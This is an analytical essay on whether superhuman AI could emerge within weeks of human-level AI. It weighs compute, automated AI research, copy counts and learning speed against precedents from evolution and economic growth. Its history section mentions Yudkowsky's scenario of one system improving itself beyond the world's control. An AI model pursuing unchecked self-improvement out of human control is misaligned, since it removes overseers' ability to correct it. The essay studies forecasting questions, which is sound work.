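# Could superhuman AI emerge within weeks? Human and machine timescales compared

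## What the claim says and how to measure "within weeks"

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff means the period between the first human-level AI and the first superhuman intelligence. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), has roughly the general ability of a median human. Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence (ASI), is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, so a program that can only play chess doesn't qualify, even if it beats everyone. Writers have imagined takeoffs lasting from minutes to centuries, and some think weeks could be enough.

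Two arguments support the claim that superhuman AI could emerge within weeks. The first is that the world will already hold so much computing power and recorded knowledge when human-level AI arrives that the new system need only draw on them to become superhuman. The second is that a system that can do AI research will build a better system, which will build a better one in less time, and so on. The arguments rest on different facts, so either could fail even if the other holds, though people often treat them as one.

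### From Good to Bostrom

The argument from self-improvement goes back at least to the mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument doesn't include an estimate of how long this would take. It also starts from a machine that already outdoes every human, so it doesn't cover the progress from median-human ability to that point, which is most of takeoff.

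Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added a calendar timescale to the claim. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he had little doubt that people could build superhuman minds shortly after human-equivalent ones, and he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first such mind awoke. He admitted that he had only analogies to offer, chiefly the rise of humankind. His distinction between two kinds of superhumanity is more useful for judging the claim. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed, while "strong superhumanity" involves more than speed. Vinge's example was that a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand dog-years might still never arrive at a human insight. More or faster hardware can produce the weak kind, but it is much less clear what would produce the strong kind or how long that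 would take.

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, began a long debate in blog posts, which they resumed in person in 2011. They disagreed about where growth would happen at least as much as about how fast it would be. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online survey of how people use the word "takeoff", Yudkowsky expected one system to improve itself until the rest of the world could no longer control it, while Hanson expected growth to spread across many projects. But Hanson was not a gradualist, since he also argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months.

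The philosopher Nick Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), which shares its title with his later book, explicitly gives the timescale in weeks. It describes a "seed AI" that makes a smarter version of itself, which then does the same. Each cycle is faster than the last, until the AI reaches radical superintelligence within "weeks, hours". Bostrom presented this as one type of scenario, not a forecast, though he thought AI would probably advance beyond human level much faster than it reached that level.

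In the 2014 book, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Weeks fall between fast and moderate. Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. The guide also lays out his argument step by step, ending with the conclusion that the transition would probably take "minutes to years". No step singles out weeks, so a reader who accepts them all could still expect a takeoff of three years.

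### How developers make an AI system

Both arguments depend on how people build AI systems today. A current system is a large neural network, a mathematical function with a vast quantity of adjustable numbers, and training is the process of setting those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the network enormous amounts of human-made text and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In post-training they refine the result, increasingly by reinforcement learning. The network attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a checker scores the attempt, and software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, that these later stages have begun to use as much computing power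 as pretraining, or more.

After training, the developers freeze the model's numbers and run the finished model, which is called inference. A model can perform better without further training by using more computing power during inference, either to write out a long chain of reasoning or to compare several attempts.

Compute means computing power. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Developers use compute for training, inference and experiments to test research ideas. These uses share the same chips, so increasing one usually leaves less compute for the others.

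Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method gets the same test score with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so tripling efficiency on the same chips increases it as much as tripling the number of chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. They round the product, 11.25, down to about tenfold a year, and warn that every factor is uncertain and the total could be much too high or too low.

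### Stored resources and the research loop

Bostrom's chapter argues that an AI system could improve without any new ideas, given access to hardware and written material that already exist. A project that reaches human level on modest hardware could expand by orders of magnitude just by buying more. A system that reads quickly could also absorb the internet, including much of what civilisation has written down.

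A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* challenged the argument by asking why a system that can read at enormous speed would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level, and why its makers would not already be using extra hardware if it is cheap and helpful. The argument works best for an AI that first appears at human level without having used any of these resources, but developers use whatever helps as soon as it helps. Another commenter suggested that a system below some threshold might be unable to use the resources at all, then conceded that the threshold itself would need explaining.

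Events have favoured the objection about text. Pretraining already uses text at the scale of the internet, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of high-quality text will run out later this decade. The part of the argument still worth taking seriously concerns compute, because the chips that trained a model can afterwards run many copies of it. Genewein and colleagues ask readers to imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's hardware allows. They find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy rose above human level, though they also note that adding copies does not make any individual model more intelligent. Whether a takeoff could happen within weeks depends mainly on a narrower question than theirs, which is how much compute developers can redirect to the new system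 in the month it arrives, since anything they have yet to build would come too late.

The second argument depends on a feedback loop described by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* As AI systems get better at research and development, they act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better AI systems and so grows again. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Some economists reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time, which is a far stronger condition.

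The speed of the loop depends on what is being improved. Developers can use a better algorithm in their own research almost at once, but a better chip requires manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. A takeoff within weeks by this route would therefore have to be mostly a software intelligence explosion, in which progress comes from better algorithms, data and code while the hardware stays roughly fixed. Its speed would still be limited by its generation time, the time needed to go once around the loop.

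The loop must also be strong, and most feedback loops in technology are weak. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If its own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives about 0.05% sooner, which nobody would notice. Feedback becomes strong only when a project's output supplies most of its own input, a point Bostrom calls the crossover. For AI, this means systems that do most of the work of AI research. A research assistant that speeds up one task in twenty would produce feedback closer to the search engine's.

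Scaling and recursive improvement can operate together. Genewein and colleagues treat them as separate pathways to superintelligence, alongside new paradigms and large collectives of AI systems, and expect gains on one to boost the others. The evidence is better for scaling, which has a decade of data to extrapolate from, than for recursive improvement, which they think has no historical precedent on which to base a forecast.

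### Where the clock starts and stops

How long a takeoff lasts depends heavily on which events mark its start and end, and the research group AI Impacts notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. Genewein and colleagues are more exact than most, defining AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first such system will already be superhuman at many things, because today's models are, even though they still lack generality.

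Their ASI is far above that level. It reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it does so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The 2010 limit prevents the experts from winning by first building an ASI of their own. A system that only matched human experts across a broad range of tasks would fall between the two definitions. Genewein and colleagues allow that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, and a measurement that ends at that point covers a much smaller advance in capability.

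A system could clear the higher bar within weeks without anyone knowing, because ten years of expert work still takes a year at ten times the speed. A takeoff of weeks to this level therefore has to mean that the system acquires the ability in that time, and in most cases the proof would come later. Bostrom's own endpoint was higher still, an intelligence vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined.

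The starting point matters just as much. The median human cannot do AI research, so a system at that level would not start the research loop. Fully automating AI research requires one or more systems that can replace expert researchers, and these could arrive before or after AI that matches the median human across the board. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success and is the trade AI companies know best. In that case, AI progress would already be accelerating when a system first matched the median human, and takeoff measured from that day would look short partly because some of it had already happened. If median-human AI comes first, the measured time includes a period before the research loop starts. The same events could then count as a takeoff of weeks if measured from the automation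 of AI research, or of years if measured from median-human AI.

The end point involves a similar choice, between a system that is superhuman at AI research and one that is superhuman at nearly everything. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could become superhuman in domains such as mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman in general. In AI research a system can quickly test whether a change helped, while in biology feedback tends to be slower, noisier and more expensive. So "a superhuman AI researcher within weeks" is a considerably weaker claim than "superintelligence within weeks", and evidence for the first does not automatically support the second.

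Some people use other start and end points. A commenter on *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* wanted to know the time from AI that triples research labour to AI that makes top human scientists obsolete, and distinguished this from the time between the first transformatively useful AI and the first that is very clearly superhuman. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That is a sensible thing to measure, but it does not give the time between two levels of machine ability.

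### The required speed-up

Once the two ends are fixed, "within weeks" can be expressed as a required speed-up, which evidence can bear on. Here, "weeks" means four weeks, and the distance from human-level AI to superhuman intelligence is measured in years of progress at today's pace. The required speed-up is how many times faster than today AI must progress to cover that distance in four weeks. A year has 52 weeks, so the required speed-up is 52/4, or 13, times the distance in years.

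| Distance, in years of progress at today's pace | Required speed-up | Time for one such year at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13-fold | 4 weeks |
| 3 | 39-fold | about 9 days |
| 10 | 130-fold | just under 3 days |

If "within weeks" can mean eight weeks, the figures in the middle column halve. The figures are averages over the whole period, so the test is harder than it looks. If the pace started at today's level and rose at a steady rate, it would have to reach 25 times that level by the end of the fourth week to average 13 times.

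Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that rate, within the same four weeks, a distance of one year corresponds to a tenfold increase in effective compute, three years to a thousandfold increase, and ten years to a ten-billionfold increase. The conversion is rough, since equal multiples of effective compute need not bring equal gains in ability.

Chan and colleagues assume that AI research is fully automated, that extra research effort keeps producing progress as it has in the historical data, and that no other bottleneck appears. Under those assumptions, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about a year and a half, at which point a year's worth of today's progress takes about five weeks. That still falls a little short of the table's first row. If takeoff is measured from full automation, it also includes the eighteen months needed to reach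 that pace.

Nobody knows which row of the table applies. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, says that the time from human-level to superintelligent AI is unknown, and that even the more gradual scenarios under discussion take years rather than centuries. The site also suggests that human ability may occupy a small part of a much wider range, so that AI would pass through it quickly. If so, AI would get from the level of the median human to that of the best human sooner, but this tells us little about how far beyond the best human it must go to outperform ten thousand experts who have a decade to work.

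Benchmarks do not settle how far AI would have to advance either. Genewein and colleagues consider measuring general intelligence above human level with any practical benchmark an unsolved problem. They also leave open whether steady exponential growth in effective compute yields linear growth in ability, exponential growth or something in between. No benchmark now in use could show whether the distance is half a year of progress at the present rate, which would need a 6.5-fold speed-up to fit into four weeks, or twenty years, which would need a 260-fold speed-up.

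## Thinking speed, copies and learning time: humans and machines compared

One of the oldest arguments for a short takeoff starts from the fact that computer parts are much faster than brain cells. A busy neuron fires a hundred or a few hundred times a second, while a modern chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, or one gigahertz. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both argued from this gap that mach
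minds could think vastly faster than human ones. Yudkowsky's best-known illustration uses a factor of a million, at which a year of thought takes 31 seconds. Dividing a gigahertz by a hundred hertz gives a factor of ten million, which shortens the year to about three seconds. A more cautious version allows a thousand clock ticks for the work of a single neural spike. The factor is then ten thousand, enough to fit more than 750 years of thought into four weeks.

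### Clock rate and thinking speed

*Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik, 2011) quotes a thought experiment in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky also used the speed-up. An uploaded mind (a brain copied into software) runs a thousand times faster than the original, so the outside world seems a thousand times slower to it. The speed of the whole mind is a premise here, but the argument from neurons and transistors has to derive it from the speed of the parts, which requires knowing how many ticks a thought takes.

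An AI chip's clock ticks a great many times for each piece of text a language model writes. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a short forum post, gives figures for the A100, a widely used AI chip. One tick lasts about a nanosecond, but reaching the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and reaching the next nearest takes 200 to 350. The model needs a long series of these fetches and calculations for each piece of text, and many have to wait for earlier ones because each layer of the network needs the result of the one before. If a model writes 100 pieces of text a second, each piece takes ten million ticks of a gigahertz clock. Such a clock ticks about ten million times as fast as a neuron fires, so the model produces pieces of text at about the rate at which a neuron fires.

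The speed of neurons is also a poor guide to the speed of human thought. Zheng and Meister gathered measurements from nearly a century of studies and found that human cognition runs at five to 20 bits a second, according to Scientific American. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The senses take in about a hundred million times as much. At ten bits a second, a person who thought for a hundred years without sleep would process about four gigabytes, which fits on a small thumb drive.

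Output in words is a better measure than either. Language models read and write in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 estimate by a research group that tracks AI trends, puts human thinking at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is about eight tokens a second. Someone who types 40 words a minute produces less than one token a second, and someone who reads 240 words a minute takes in about five. Model speeds vary with the model and the price, but at a round 100 tokens a second, a model writes over a hundred times faster than the typist and about twelve times faster than people think. It reads even faster, because a chip can process all the words of an existing document at once but has to generate new words one at a time.

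But models often use more words than people do to finish the same job. Epoch AI looked at software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and found that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour. To match the person's speed, it would have to write between 28 and 280 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, it would finish a 100,000-token task in 17 minutes and a million-token task in nearly three hours.

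A single copy of a 2025 model works at roughly human speed, perhaps a few times faster, and can run around the clock. Developers can speed up a copy by using specialised chips or serving fewer users at once from each chip. Even then, it would be far short of ten thousand times human speed.

### How many researchers the chips could run

Copies are a stronger basis for the claim than speed. Chan and colleagues estimate how many human researchers a developer's existing chips could match if AI systems reached expert level at AI research. OpenAI alone, they reckon, can generate about 10¹³ (ten trillion) tokens a day. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ (half a million) tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues count that as one researcher's working day. Then

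10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷,

or 20 million researchers. They allow a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range from two million to 200 million. Frontier companies today employ thousands.

The divisor is the less reliable of the two numbers. A model that runs for a working day may not necessarily accomplish what a person does in that time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) reports that the best systems of the time matched experts on RE-Bench only up to a time limit of about four hours. If a model falls behind after that, no number of extra tokens will make up the missing work.

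Epoch AI, whose method Chan and colleagues follow, shows how much depends on this choice. It first estimates OpenAI's daily output in two ways. The company's chips could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day for running models, enough for 10 to 100 trillion tokens at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Customer traffic, which includes about four billion ChatGPT messages a day and use by other software, suggests 20 trillion. Epoch AI settles on 19 trillion and then tries different exchange rates between tokens and human work.

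| What counts as one person's working day | Tokens per day of work | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking at 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 80 million |
| RE-Bench runs (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 | 20 million |
| GPT-5 on METR's software tasks (Epoch AI) | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| A brain's arithmetic, at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second (Epoch AI) | not used | about 100,000 |

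The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 800. Epoch AI's own central estimate, which blends the first and third rows, is seven million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate applies only to tasks that AI systems can already do.

Chan and colleagues also assume that an expert-level system costs about as much to run as today's models. The first such system might well cost more, because its developer may have reached expert level by spending heavily on long chains of reasoning. If a day of expert work took a hundred times as many tokens, the automated workforce would shrink from 20 million to 200,000. If it took ten thousand times as many, the workforce would be 2,000, no larger than a present-day research staff.

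Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that cloud providers buy most of their computing power to serve customers, so it would not be free for research. Running the full 20 million researchers would take every chip a company now uses to serve customers. The company could turn those customers away for a month, but it would lose their revenue. I think this is more a cost than a barrier, since a company that believed it was a month from superintelligence might gladly accept that loss.

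Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, project from memory chip shipments that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models, or billions on cheaper ones. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run agents is growing faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold over the same period. Even at 4.6-fold a year, however, that capacity grows by only about 12% in four weeks.

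The steepest trend in this literature comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who combine two growth rates. The cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold, so the number of AI researchers of fixed ability could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows at most 4% a year. Since a 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%, they claim that AI cognitive labour is growing 600 times faster than human cognitive labour. This figure compares growth rates, so it would be just as large if the AI workforce were still tiny.

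The estimate of a tenfold yearly fall in cost is shaky because it rests largely on one comparison, between GPT-3.5 at $20 per million tokens in 2022 and a better-scoring model at $0.04 less than three years later. Chan and colleagues cite falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test, and note that cheaper hardware explains part of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse count the growth in hardware separately, so they may be counting some of it twice. One rule of thumb in their footnotes would put the yearly gain in running efficiency at only about threefold, and the growth in AI researchers at about eightfold.

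Even if the AI research workforce did grow 25-fold a year, it would grow by only 28% in four weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a workforce that starts with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers, which at their rate would take about seventeen months to overtake the world's ten million human researchers. A takeoff within weeks would therefore depend mainly on the size of the AI workforce on the first day.

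### Learning from less

A person who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million words, or roughly 300 million tokens. A model trained on ten trillion tokens has processed more than thirty thousand times as many. These are round numbers for illustration, and they make human learning look more efficient than it is because they leave out twenty years of seeing, touching and trying things out. Training also gives the model some knowledge of nearly every subject people have written about. But a person can learn one new thing from a few examples, which is far less material than a model needs.

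MacAskill and Moorhouse compare computation instead of words. They use an earlier estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in learning by adulthood. They extend past trends to suppose that training a future model, which they call GPT-6, would take about 10²⁹ FLOP. They wrote before OpenAI released a model under that name. If their supposed model were as capable as a person, it would have used roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn. This ratio depends on a guess about which model would match a human. It also covers human learning only from birth, which excludes the evolution that shaped the newborn brain.

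Machines need enormous amounts of practice, so they learn slowly wherever practice is scarce or expensive. They partly make up for this by getting through practice faster, since a training run takes months, while a childhood takes two decades. Every copy also starts with what the original learned.

MacAskill and Moorhouse instead see this difference in compute as room for improvement. The brain shows that a physical system can reach human ability on 10²⁴ FLOP. If AI systems now need 100,000 times more, better algorithms could in principle make them 100,000 times more efficient without new chips. They add that the brain is unlikely to be the limit, because it cannot use some techniques available to software and, by the standards of AI training, sees too little data for its size, perhaps by a factor of 10,000.

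A large gap can mean both that today's methods are wasteful and that a software intelligence explosion would not soon run out of things to improve. But the size of the gap does not determine how fast the improvements would come. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, as it has recently, a 100,000-fold gain would take ten and a half years. Achieving it in four weeks would require progress about 136 times faster than today's.

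In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) argues that learning itself could be quick. He starts from research on human experts, who do well because practice has given them good mental representations. These let them see at once what matters in a situation and what is likely to follow. Practice builds such representations only when it comes with feedback, but the feedback need not come from acting in the world. Strong chess players, for example, improve mostly by studying published games, guessing the grandmaster's next move and checking whether they were right. An AI system could learn the same way from many thousands of games at once, and from recorded conversations, mathematical proofs and computer code.

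Sotala's example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its versions had trained for perhaps a year in total, against Lee's two decades as a professional, so it had learned about twenty times faster. Sotala sees no reason for learning speed to stop improving at the human level, which owes much to accidents of biology such as the width of the birth canal. Among people, greater ability is linked to greater achievement even at the top. In a long-running American study of gifted children, 32% of those in the highest quarter of the top 1% earned doctorates, compared with 20% in the lowest quarter. Sotala finds no practical lower bound on the time an AI system would need to become superhuman, and concludes that scenarios of "mere days or weeks" remain plausible.

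Failing to find a lower bound on learning time gives no reason to think that the true time is near zero. The one measured case in the argument, Go, took a year, which is thirteen times four weeks. Go is also close to ideal for a machine, because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and can always determine who won. Sotala reproduces a list of professions in which human experts perform poorly, including court judges, parole officers and intelligence analysts, usually because they rarely find out whether they were right. An AI system could not make up for this lack of feedback by reading more, and it would have to excel at tasks like these to be superhuman.

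Sotala concedes that many of the advantages depend on the system's computing power, and that physics would probably need new experiments. A new human-level system would already have read much of the recorded material he had in mind, so the gain would have to come from studying it better.

### A million workers for a week

A million people working for a week do as much labour as one person working for a million weeks, or about 19,000 years. If the two were interchangeable, the workforce estimate would show that superhuman AI could emerge within weeks.

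Economists usually assume that adding researchers speeds up research less than proportionally, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. MacAskill and Moorhouse adopt a conservative version of this rule, in which a hundred times as many researchers make research about 30 times faster. Under the same rule, a ten-thousandfold increase, from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, would speed up research about a thousandfold, well above the 130-fold needed to fit ten years of progress into four weeks. The conclusion then depends on whether a rule drawn from ordinary growth in research still works at ten thousand times the staff. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year. In a July 2026 report carried on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, Phil Trammell discusses how the difficulty of dividing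 and recombining work could cap the progress of millions of virtual researchers.

The rule would fail for problems whose steps must be done in order. Suppose a problem takes fifty steps, each needing a day's thought about the result of the previous one. One researcher would need fifty days, and so would a million, unless some of them could guess later results in advance. Otherwise, only a faster thinker could finish sooner.

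Adding more copies also does not produce a better mind. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest chess player, played a game against "the world", in which four strong players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Kasparov won. Unlike the crowd, copies of one model have all learned the same things, so they will tend to miss the same things. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues note that if a crowd of mediocre researchers cannot replace one genius, then a modest gain in the ability of each copy could be worth more than any number of extra copies. This would favour a fast takeoff, provided the first gains came quickly.

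The token figures allow a rough estimate of how much sequential thinking would fit into four weeks. At 100 tokens a second, Chan and colleagues' ten trillion tokens a day would keep about 1.2 million copies running continuously. Each copy would do 17 researcher-days of work a day, or about 480 in four weeks, which is two years of work for a person. A human researcher works 20 days in that time, so each copy would do 24 times as much. If the copies used as many tokens as GPT-5 does on METR's tasks, they would do only 1.5 to 15 times as much. On work where each question depends on the previous result, copies at this speed might therefore achieve the 13-fold speed-up required for one year of today's progress but not the 39-fold required for three, even if they never had to wait for an experiment to finish.

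## Precedents: evolution, economic growth, games and benchmarks

No one has yet run a million AI researchers for four weeks, so people who disagree about takeoff look for earlier cases in which ability or output rose suddenly. They cite human evolution most often.

### Human evolution

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split perhaps six million years ago, about 1% of the time since animals became common in the fossil record. Humans have since landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees still use stones to crack nuts. Yet human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference in ability to better algorithms for processing information. He argued that AI systems could improve in the same way and much faster.

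Yudkowsky saw no sign in the fossil record that brain evolution had slowed down, as it would have if each improvement had been far harder to find than the one before. The brain also uses about 20% of the body's energy, so a mutation that let a smaller brain do the same thinking would have saved food. But the brains of human ancestors grew. Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms had made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

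Yudkowsky expected machine progress to speed up because an AI system that redesigned itself would get better at making improvements as it improved, whereas natural selection did not get better at improving brains as brains improved. A system too weak to find significant improvements would stall, while one just strong enough would improve faster and faster. He did not claim to know how long this would take, and allowed for anything from seconds to years. Fossils are evidence about whether improvements get harder to find, but not about how long an AI system would need to find them.

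Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, accepted that human ability had shot up but gave a different reason for it. Natural selection favours traits that help animals leave offspring, and for most of the past a talent for technology did little to help. Chimpanzees are bad at science because nothing in their history favoured being good at it. But AI developers want useful systems from the start, so they should get a slightly useful system before a very useful one. A commenter on Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020) compared human evolution to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra to solve a physics problem and learns it much faster than a beginner would. The student's ability in algebra would jump suddenly, even though their progress in physics had been smooth.

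Yudkowsky answers that natural selection adds a few genes at a time. Whatever it favoured, the human case shows that a small change to a chimpanzee-like mind can open up many fields at once. AI developers might come across a similar change after years of work on systems that lack it. Christiano does not rule this out. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an overview of their debate, he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

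Christiano's reply holds only if simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and if AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. Ngo put the chance of the first at 50% and the second at only 30%, because he thinks developers may spend long periods looking in the wrong direction.

His doubt about the chimpanzees comes partly from a calculation about copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill reaches 1/(1 − p) learners on average, counting the one who gets it wrong. That is 10 learners at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Culture might therefore be nearly useless to a species until its members copy well, and then quite suddenly become valuable, even if evolution had favoured it throughout. A commenter objected that easy skills would take hold before hard ones, so the total stock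 of culture need not jump.

Another commenter in the dispute about why chimpanzees have no language pointed out that Ngo's numbers seemed to imply only about a 15% chance that Christiano's reply was right, and asked why Ngo had moved just slightly towards a fast takeoff. Ngo answered that this deep into an argument he loses confidence that anyone is still arguing about the right thing, which seems reasonable here.

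Much of the human gain may have come from groups rather than individual brains. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of thinking together. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could run a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy. Evans and colleagues call these leaps "intelligence explosions", which is a loose use of the term because the changes took centuries or longer. They expect the next one to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and think that a single mind far more capable than everyone else may never exist.

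The essay understates the role of biology, since human brains did grow, and larger brains use a lot of energy. But people had brains of modern size long before they farmed, and nearly everything they have built came afterwards. Human culture was also limited by the time people needed to grow up, teach and travel. AI agents can pass on what they learn in seconds, so a social route to superintelligence need not be slow, except where it has to wait for people. Evans and colleagues expect people to remain part of it, but they don't estimate how long it would take.

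If culture explains the human surge, the analogy with AI has another weakness. Pope argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it, because only genes passed to the next generation. Once culture let people pass on what they learned, human ability rose sharply. AI training has never lost learning on that scale, so it has no similar gain to make. A smaller loss remains, because what a finished model works out on one job doesn't carry over to the next unless its developers store it or train the model again.

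### Two million years of economic growth

Hanson (1998) took his precedent from economics. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. For most of that time the estimates depend on guesses about population, because most people lived near subsistence and output rose with their number. Hanson found that the whole series fits three periods of exponential growth, which he called modes, and he put the growth of animal brains before them for comparison. These figures come from his May 2000 revision.

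| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size of the largest) | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold |

If the next change of mode brings one of the same three speed-ups, world output would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. At the slowest of these rates, it would more than triple in four weeks. By December 2000 Hanson was writing of a doubling time in days, though he said the history only "weakly suggests" it. In his later scenario for such growth, software copies of human brains could do skilled work, so anyone who bought a computer would also be buying a worker, and the economy could grow as fast as factories could make computers.

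The forecast depends heavily on Hanson's choice of curve. In the same paper he fitted a simpler model, a sum of four exponentials. Its average error is 1.8%, against 1.7% for the model in the table, so the two fit almost equally well. But in the simpler model the current doubling time is 15 years, and the next could be about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years. Across both models, the forecasts range from nine days to four years.

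Hanson's preferred model also implied dates that had already passed when he calculated them. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as farming or hunting, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. In the model, growth speeds up towards a doubling every 6.3 years, but actual growth has slowed. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, ending in 1975. The next took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer.

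Even if output came to double every two weeks, the change to that pace could take much longer. Yudkowsky quotes a 2008 blog post in which Hanson expected the transition to last "a few years at most". Hanson's precedent also concerns output, which could grow enormously through an increase in the number of human-level workers, without any of them becoming superhuman.

Yudkowsky altogether rejects Hanson's method of forecasting from similar past cases and ignoring the details of the new one, because people disagree about which cases are similar. The futurist Ray Kurzweil compared the coming change to the steady improvement of computer chips, while someone in an online discussion compared it to past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true. Yudkowsky also points to the 1970s, when a known relation between inflation and unemployment shifted once the US central bank tried to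 exploit it. He expects growth trends to shift in the same way once the minds that produce the growth begin to change. This is a good reason to distrust Hanson's figure, but it doesn't provide a better estimate.

The economist Michael Kremer read the same history as one continuous acceleration. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) summarises Kremer's (1993) finding that, for about a million years, the population's percentage growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. More people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people, so each doubling takes less time than the last. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next 500, the next 250 and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years, and the quantity becomes infinite on a fixed date.

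In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Hanson's hyperbola for world output reached infinity in 2004, and with an average error of 10% it fitted the past much worse than his exponentials did. The acceleration stopped because people in rich countries began to have fewer children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that this limit might not apply where machine intelligence can replace human labour, because the supply of computers does not depend on how many children people have. That is the best reason to think the old pattern could return, but AI Impacts finds it unclear how much weight the long trend deserves against the recent slowdown.

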